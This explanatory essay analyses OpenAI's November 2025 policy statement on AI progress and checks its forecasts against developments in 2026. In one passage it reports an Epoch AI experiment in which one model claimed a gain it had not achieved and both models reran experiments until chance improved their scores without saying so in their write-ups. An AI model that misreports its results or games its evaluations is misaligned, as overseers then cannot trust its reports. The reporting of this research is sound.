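# OpenAI's November 2025 statement "AI progress and recommendations"

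## What OpenAI published, and the circumstances

*AI progress and recommendations* is a policy statement of about 1,300 words that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted on its website on 6 November 2025. In it, OpenAI forecast that AI would start making discoveries within a few years, called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and made five recommendations, mostly to governments and the other leading developers. OpenAI is itself a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, so it was also making recommendations about its own regulation.

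The post lists only "OpenAI" as its author, though Sam Altman, the chief executive, shared it on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Issues Warning on AI’s Acceleration From Inside the Fast Lane*. The company's leaders had signed a statement on superintelligence in May 2023. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed another in November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The 2025 post states a company position, and readers cannot tell who inside OpenAI held which part of it.

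### The forecast and the warning

OpenAI begins with the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. The company writes that machines passed the popular version of the test and daily life mostly went on as before. It argues that most people still think of AI as chatbots and better search, and underrate systems that already beat the best humans at some intellectual competitions. It then forecasts that AI will make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

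OpenAI also reassures readers that day-to-day life will "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. In the next paragraph, it acknowledges that the economic transition may be very difficult and that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" may have to change. Both could be true, for instance if AI changed people's work well before their other routines, but OpenAI does not explain how it reconciles them. It then describes the benefits it expects in health, drug development, climate modeling and education.

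The warning takes up one paragraph. OpenAI does not define superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, used the word in much the same way in an essay published the same day, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that.

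OpenAI draws two conclusions from the danger. One is that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers and users intend, and OpenAI concedes that the technical work is unfinished. The other is that safety research can help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that makes the next one more capable. Neither conclusion commits OpenAI to much. The company does not say whether "deploy" includes using such a system inside the lab that built it, whether the field should slow down, or who would decide.

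### The five recommendations

Three recommendations take up most of the rest of the statement. OpenAI wants the frontier labs to agree on safety principles and tell one another about new risks. It also wants public oversight to match AI's capability. AI at about today's level would get very little new regulation, while superintelligence that arrives faster than society can adapt would require close work with the executive branches of several countries. Finally, OpenAI wants governments to encourage a resilience ecosystem, meaning the tools, standards, monitoring and emergency teams that would limit harm from AI as the cybersecurity field limits harm on the internet.

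The other two get a short paragraph each. OpenAI asks frontier labs and governments for "ongoing reporting and measurement" of AI's impacts because they are hard to predict. It gives the example of employment, writing that AI's effect on jobs has been difficult to anticipate partly because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's. A worker who can do the hard part of a job can usually do the easy part too, but AI often can't. So it makes sense to measure AI's effects in practice and use the results to guide decisions.

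That reasoning works well for effects that build up gradually, such as changes in hiring, but less well for the catastrophic risks in the same post, since a measurement that arrives after a catastrophe comes too late to help avoid it. OpenAI also leaves out most of what would make the idea an obligation: what to measure, how often, whether to publish the figures, who checks them, and what happens to a lab that declines. "Impacts" is also vague. A lab could publish quarterly figures on usage and productivity, not disclose a dangerous failure, and still satisfy the recommendation as written. OpenAI returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents.

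The last recommendation is "building for individual empowerment". OpenAI wants society to set only broad limits on the use of AI and otherwise leave adults to use it "on their own terms". It expects access to advanced AI to become a "foundational utility" in the coming years, on a par with electricity, clean water or food. It also thinks society should support making the tools widely available, but does not name a government, agency or company that should do any of this.

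The comparison with utilities could justify quite different policies. Electricity and water companies commonly have to serve every household in their area, at prices controlled by a regulator. On that model, OpenAI would become a regulated supplier. Most countries instead leave food to a competitive market and help the people who cannot afford it. OpenAI does not choose between these models or say who would pay. The word "adults" implies an age limit and therefore some way of checking age, which the company does not discuss. It is also unclear whether "advanced AI" could one day include the superintelligent systems that OpenAI says nobody should deploy without reliable control. If it does, wide access would conflict with that earlier warning, and the post gives no rule for resolving the conflict. OpenAI sells the access, so it has a commercial interest in how the conflict is resolved.

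### The weeks around the post

On 27 October 2025, ten days before the post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, mostly about energy and industry. Lehane (2025) asked the government to set a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, speed up environmental permits, and extend a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI servers and data centers. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing.

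Lehane's section on safety is more relevant to the post. He wanted Congress to override (or "preempt") state rules on the safety and security of frontier models for companies that worked voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. He also wanted CAISI to guard against "burdensome international regulations". In the November post, OpenAI wrote one sentence about the state-law question and wrote approvingly of coordination among countries. The two documents are compatible, but Lehane's requests for relief from regulation are far more specific than anything OpenAI wrote there about oversight.

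The day after Lehane's letter, OpenAI finished converting its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and held equity worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received a 27% stake and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, as Fortune (2025) reported, and the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. Taylor also announced that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience". He compared resilience to cybersecurity, as OpenAI's post did nine days later, so at least one of the post's five recommendations already had OpenAI funding committed to it.

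At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke of a federal "backstop" that would help the company finance its data centers. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* treated the remark as a request for government support. Late that evening she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. On 6 November, the day of the post, Altman denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centers, in a message that Tom's Hardware reproduced. On 7 November officials told Bloomberg Government that the idea was not under consideration, according to its *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

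Senator Elizabeth Warren was not satisfied, and linked Friar's remark to Lehane's submission in a letter of 18 November, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. She asked the White House what help it planned to give AI companies. She was right that Lehane wanted to extend the tax credit to data centers. Her case on loan guarantees is weaker, because Lehane had asked for those to help manufacturers of products such as electrical steel and transformers. There is no sign that OpenAI timed the post to answer any of this. But the company recommended in the post that governments use "industrial policy" to build up AI resilience, and that phrase had become awkward for it that same week.

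Suleyman's essay announced a new superintelligence team at Microsoft and asked how anyone could contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer. He proposed restricting the kind of system Microsoft builds to "humanist superintelligence", which would tend to specialize in particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and have limited autonomy. OpenAI agreed that the problem was unsolved, but its condition applied to deployment, and it did not rule out any kind of system.

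### What OpenAI had proposed in 2023

Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had made a more demanding proposal in "Governance of superintelligence", dated 22 May 2023, which *Open AI’s Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) reprints. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, for example through a joint project under major governments or a cap on how fast AI capability grows each year. They also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.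 Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt.

So the lenient treatment of weaker models was not new in 2025. The larger change was in what OpenAI proposed for the strongest ones.

| Subject | May 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | Exempt below a significant capability threshold | Minimal new rules at about today's level, and no patchwork of state laws |
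| Strongest models | An international authority with powers to inspect, audit and restrict | Close work with executive branches and agencies of several countries |
| Pace of development | A possible cap on yearly growth in capability | Research to inform a decision on whether to slow down |
| Limits on what users may do | People around the world decide democratically | "Society" defines broad bounds |

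OpenAI said in 2025 that if superintelligence comes too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, typical regulation will not be able to do much either. This does not explain why the company dropped the idea of an international inspectorate, which is not typical regulation and which "Governance of superintelligence" had proposed in 2023 for exactly this case.

The language on users changed less. *AI systems + Democracy Maps* (2023) quotes a passage in which the three leaders already wanted individuals to have a lot of control over their AI within wide bounds. They admitted that they did not know how to let the world set those bounds democratically, and planned to experiment. The 2025 statement kept the bounds but dropped the question of how to set them. It also left out a 2023 argument against trying to stop superintelligence. The Decoder reported that the three leaders thought stopping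 it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

### First reactions

Much of the press led with the risks. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) called the post one of the company's starkest warnings yet, although OpenAI's leaders had used the stronger term "existential risk" in 2023. Other outlets led with the timeline. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI calls for superintelligence safety* opened with the forecast of "significant discoveries" by 2028.

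Some of the coverage made OpenAI sound keener on regulation than it was. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reported that OpenAI had called for independent audits and pre-deployment testing, neither of which is in the post. It also omitted the post's most immediate policy request, which was for minimal new rules for almost all of today's AI.

Few specialists in AI safety or policy responded directly to the post that November. More often, people asked why companies that are unsure how to control superintelligence keep racing to build it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race* put that question to several technology executives, who spoke more about the general dilemma than about OpenAI's text. Pavan Kushwaha, who runs the cybersecurity company Kratikal, replied that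 if one developer pauses, another will continue, which could increase the global risk. This is a serious objection to one company stopping alone, but it does not rule out the possibility OpenAI had raised, that the whole field might slow down together. Any such slowdown would need an agreement that competitors could trust.

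## What the post predicted, and what happened

Most of OpenAI's forecasts contain a number or a date, and thirteen months later there is enough evidence to check them. But OpenAI does not define "AI researcher", "level of intelligence", "very small", "soon" or "surprisingly constant", so whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on how strictly one reads those terms.

### Longer software tasks

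OpenAI wrote that AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour, and that it expected systems to handle tasks of days or weeks "soon". The usual measure comes from METR, which tests AI models. It measures how long software tasks take human professionals, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. At the end of 2024 that length was 41 minutes for the best available model, OpenAI's o1. A year later it was 2 hours 53 minutes for the best model METR had tested, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), so OpenAI's figure of more than an hour was accurate, and perhaps low.

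The prediction of "days" came true within about eight months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin put the best models at tasks of 12 to 24 hours, or one and a half to three working days. METR no longer had tasks hard enough to measure those models properly, so nobody could confirm or rule out "weeks" on the same scale. If the four-month doubling time Wiblin gave continued, models would reach 40-hour tasks, or one working week, between October 2026 and February 2027.

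There are good reasons to discount these figures. The tasks are clearly specified software work, which AI companies can train for intensively because a computer can check the answers. The people METR times are new to the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. The figures also require a model to succeed only half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, this means it always completes about a third of such tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

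The time horizon is much shorter when models must be more reliable. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, wrote that models could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability in April 2026, and that they looked on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. An employer who needed that reliability could not yet give them a task of several days.

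### The falling price of AI

OpenAI estimated that the cost of "a given level of intelligence" had fallen 40-fold each year over the previous few years. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $2.50 in one year and about 6 cents in two. The price would halve roughly every 2.3 months.

OpenAI gives no method or source. Independent researchers usually pick a benchmark score and track over time the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, did this for the research group Epoch AI on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found an average fall of 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses a measured cost per task, estimates about 30-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025)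 cites earlier work that found a 24.5-fold fall on one mathematics benchmark, MATH 500, but only a 3.23-fold fall on another, AIME 2024.

| Estimate | Fall per year | A $100 task one year later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's November 2025 post | 40-fold | $2.50 |
| CatalystNeuro | about 30-fold | $3.33 |
| MATH 500, cited in *The Price of Progress* | 24.5-fold | $4.08 |
| Roodman and Bye, mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | $5.26 to $6.25 |
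| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | $7.69 |
| Roodman and Bye, games | 7- to 10-fold | $10.00 to $14.29 |
| AIME 2024, cited in *The Price of Progress* | 3.23-fold | $30.96 |

Some of the spread comes from how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down. OpenAI's figure of 40-fold a year is plausible for a recent ability but too high for an older one. If the rate slows steadily between Roodman and Bye's two figures, the $100 task costs about 28 cents after two years, more than four times its cost at OpenAI's rate.

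The average is a better guide to the general rate than any one pair of models, but it is easy to find a pair for which the price fell faster than OpenAI's number. An o3 model from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

Nils Lehr, replying to Roodman and Bye, objected that prices may have fallen partly because investors are subsidizing users. Subsidies seem unlikely to explain much of a 13-fold fall. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, so at least one leading lab was charging well above its running costs. Another reader objected more convincingly that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who signs off, and that those costs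 probably fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark answer.

### Discoveries in 2026

OpenAI expected AI to be capable of making "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" it could make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The post's definition of discoveries includes knowledge that AI finds autonomously and knowledge that people find with its help.

Small discoveries by AI came almost at once. In December 2025, Transformer reported an experiment by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 developed a new mechanism that made cloning 79 times more efficient. By July 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which is among the evidence Wiblin reviews.

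The larger results began in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

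Credit for the idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, told Live Science that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents deserve less credit for originality, but the proof still counts as a discovery in OpenAI's broad sense.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. By his own account, Alpöge guided the search, starting with an easier setting and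 then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion toward the end. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have no humanly understandable explanation of why, which is much of what they usually want from a proof.

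On 2 December Anthropic posted a far shorter result, a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a standard generalization of ordinary space) must map some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

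These discoveries are larger than the "very small" ones OpenAI expected in 2026, and its forecast was about two years too cautious. Their early arrival does not contradict the phrase "2028 and beyond", which gave a date by which the company was confident of larger discoveries. The big results are all in mathematics, where a computer can confirm an answer without a laboratory or a clinical trial. They are weaker evidence about drug development and materials science, where OpenAI also expected AI to speed up progress.

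Many other people were even more cautious. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, but models reached 94% by September.

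Todd found that company leaders, by contrast, tended to be slightly too optimistic. On discoveries, OpenAI's post is an exception to that pattern.

His conclusion fits mathematics better than AI in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, and that most of the other benchmark forecasts it checked were fairly close. The scenario *AI 2027*, which described very fast progress toward superintelligence, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, and later raised that to about 75%.

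### How close AI is to an AI researcher

The post's vaguest claim is that the best systems of November 2025 were closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher. OpenAI does not explain what the percentage measures. It could be the share of a researcher's tasks that AI can do, or how much of the work of building an AI researcher is finished.

These are very different, because one slow step can hold up a whole research project. If AI makes 80% of the work a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100)), and no further improvement to the first part can push that above five. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about a 2026 study by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, makes this argument using Amdahl's law, the rule behind this calculation.

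OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the claim. In it, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

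By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all its agents, including subagents started by other agents, and dividing by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday. The figure measures running time, including time spent on dead ends, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output".

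OpenAI's figures on success are more useful. Between January and July, its agents generally got better at tasks of several lengths. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments each, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too. It warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures. OpenAI set and defined the intern goal and judged its own result, but the definition is modest enough to make its claim believable.

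AI models have done worse in outside tests of independent research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

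Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported that it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups disclosed little or none of this. The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, but they still could not fully match its method, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

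The experiment covers a single problem, and its standard is a published success that many capable people with the same budget would also fail to match. The Kirgis study is useful here because it used different questions and human judges. Agents with web access worked on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. R&D World reported that these graders gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both, citing weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. The graders already had their own answers, which may have made them harsh, but the faults they listed are basic.

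AI did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce known faults in a model, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had at most eight hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. Every attempt was scored on public benchmarks, but Epoch's task also had a score to optimize, so measurability alone does not explain why AI did better here. Beating a day's work by a good researcher is probably much easier than matching a successful paper.

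Everyday research work falls in between. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and the best two scored 65% on average. In November Epoch AI tried newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

If OpenAI meant that AI could do 80% of a researcher's tasks, the figure was somewhat high for November 2025 but not absurd. If it meant that an independent AI researcher was nearly finished, the 2026 tests count against the claim, as does OpenAI's own timetable, which allowed 28 months from the post for the remaining 20%.

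### Daily life

OpenAI's prediction that daily life would still feel "surprisingly constant" has held up so far, at least on average. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Todd found no large effect on employment or GDP by October.

Use has grown much faster than any effect on those totals. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Programmers have noticed more change than most people. Wiblin quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and programmer, who called AI agents slop in October 2025 and two months later wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

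OpenAI made this prediction for "the next few years", so one year is an early test. The prediction is also hard to prove wrong, because OpenAI named no measure of how constant life feels and "surprisingly" is vague.

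## Should oversight depend on how capable AI is?

OpenAI's forecasts matter for policy because it recommends light rules for AI that society has time to absorb, and a different kind of oversight for AI that arrives too fast. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI may develop as earlier technologies did, or superintelligence may arrive and spread faster than society can adapt.
2. If AI develops as earlier technologies did, conventional policy should work. So "most developers", open-source models and "almost all deployments" of today's technology should face minimal new regulation, and today's AI should not face a "50-state patchwork".
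3. If superintelligence arrives too fast, typical regulation will not be able to do much either.
4. In that case, labs will probably need to work closely with the executive branches of several countries and with agencies such as their AI safety institutes.

In effect, OpenAI treats these possibilities as stages, with light rules now and close work with governments later, though calling them "two schools of thought" suggests that people have to pick one. It writes that AI at around today's level already fits the "normal technology" view. Someone therefore has to be able to tell when the light rules should end.

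### Where the line would fall

OpenAI doesn't specify how capable AI must be before oversight should change, or who would decide when it has reached that point, though the company's leaders called for a threshold in 2023. The phrase "today's technology" also becomes outdated quickly. By July 2026, the best models could handle far longer tasks than when the statement was published, and the statement gives no way to tell whether they still qualify for minimal regulation.

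It is also unclear what a threshold would measure. OpenAI wants oversight "commensurate with capabilities", but its two scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI develops and spreads. Society might have plenty of time to adapt to a very capable system that only a few laboratories use, but not to a weaker one that a billion people start using in the same week. The laboratory system would face stricter oversight than the popular one under a rule based on capability, and looser oversight under a rule based on speed.

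The words "most" and "almost all" leave open whether OpenAI itself would face new rules. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so strict rules for all of them would still spare "most developers". But OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state laws covers all AI at about today's level, with no exception for the labs that build the strongest models. On the most natural reading, OpenAI could accept new federal rules for itself but wanted relief from state ones. OpenAI could have named an agency to set the exact threshold in one sentence, though a short statement can reasonably leave the threshold itself to others.

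### What "normal technology" implies

If conventional policy tools work on AI, that is a reason to use them. Medicines, cars and electricity are normal technologies, and governments test, license and inspect all three. OpenAI's case for "minimal" new regulation also depends on existing law already dealing well enough with today's AI, but OpenAI does not argue for this. One of its own priorities, protecting the privacy of people's conversations with AI, would probably require a new law.

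The phrase "normal technology" comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom OpenAI does not name. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses it as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. They contrast their view with the idea of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species.

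OpenAI adopts the description of AI as a normal technology but limits the prediction to AI at about today's level. Narayanan and Kapoor apply it to much more capable AI too, although they present it as the median outcome, not a certainty. They also argue in their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

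They later argued against extraordinary interventions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), partly because, in Stephen Downes' summary, these bypass the normal processes of governance. That objection counts against OpenAI's plan for superintelligence, which relies on executive branches on the grounds that ordinary regulation would not be enough. The essay therefore gives little support to OpenAI's argument as a whole.

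Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not support light rules for today's AI either, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. The reviewer notes that the essay's argument about superintelligence does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes, misinformation and the displacement of workers.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, rejects the prediction itself. The group expects AI to start improving itself recursively within two to ten years, causing a profound jump in capability. It also disputes that important institutions adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to fields such as criminal justice and medicine, where most predictive tools still use decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace.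 Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions.

However, many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They also argue that there are limits to how fast learning can happen in the real world, since self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the amount of experience a future AI will need is not fixed.

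So far, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy and the AI Futures Project on some kinds of capability. Unemployment has hardly changed, while AI has solved mathematical problems far sooner than most experts expected. The labs are the important exception to slow adoption, because OpenAI's researchers already use agents heavily and recursive self-improvement would begin with research inside the labs.

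Both of OpenAI's scenarios could be true at once, with ordinary life adapting at its usual pace while a few companies change very quickly. A government that waited for signs of disruption in the wider economy could act too late. A useful threshold would have to depend at least partly on what happens inside the labs.

### Uniform rules and the states

Three months before the post, OpenAI had made a fuller case against a patchwork of state laws in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In its announcement of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the roughly 1,000 AI bills then in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety. It compared this danger to the effects of the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which made housing much harder to build because few people had understood its wider consequences. It added that new companies often cannot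 afford the cost of compliance as large ones can, and that Chinese developers probably would not obey state laws.

The argument against duplication is a good one, because a lab that has to give two states the same safety information in different formats does more paperwork without making anyone safer. The other arguments, about start-ups and Chinese companies, are weaker against laws written for the most powerful models. Few start-ups train such models, and a Chinese company that ignored California's rules might ignore federal rules too.

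OpenAI's proposed solution also had a gap, because a lab could have satisfied a state disclosure law through an agreement that required no public disclosure. OpenAI wanted California to treat a frontier developer as compliant if the company had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, or had signed the European Union's AI Code of Practice. But the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made with the US government did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

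The Senate had already voted 99–1 in the summer of 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill, as the Senate Commerce Committee announced. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for certain state laws, and the vote came only after that deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Still, supporters of a moratorium could not find even 50 votes, as Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that October.

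Hashim was writing about whether safety advocates should accept broad preemption of state laws in exchange for federal regulation of frontier AI. Anton Leicht and Dean Ball thought they should, because they expected the advocates' bargaining position to get worse. Hashim thought this deal would betray allies who cared about other issues, such as child safety. He proposed that Congress override state laws only on the frontier risks the new federal law covered.

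President Trump took a different approach on 11 December 2025, five weeks after OpenAI's post. In the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, and asked his advisers to draft a law preempting state rules. The draft was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI.

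OpenAI had written in a footnote to a federal submission that March that preemption "will require an act of Congress". National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025), published three days before Trump's order, predicted that opponents would use the footnote in court. The footnote would be a strong argument against an order that canceled state laws directly. Trump's order does not cancel them and requests legislation, which is consistent with the footnote.

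Meanwhile, the states kept legislating. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes and praises three state laws. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Illinois' SB 315 adds independent checks on what companies disclose. OpenAI has been less friendly to these laws than that praise suggests. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI has accused the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 while it was being debated. Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also campaigned against the RAISE Act's main sponsor.

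### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI gave its most detailed answer in June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal legislation. The blueprint says that the three state laws "share common requirements" and should be the foundation of a national one. It calls this "reverse federalism", because states develop the rules and Congress then adopts them. The shared requirements are hard to reconcile with the idea of a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety, where the states had mostly copied one another.

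Under the plan, frontier companies would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents, protect unreleased models from theft and hire an independent auditor every year. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same frontier risks, but states could still regulate other matters, such as the protection of young people. This is close to the narrow trade that Hashim had suggested. OpenAI now accepted binding rules for frontier labs, a point the November post had left unclear.

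CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants outside assessors to check how labs use powerful models internally and how much progress they are making toward recursive self-improvement. These checks would help if the labs were changing quickly while the economy still looked normal, provided there is a way to measure such progress.

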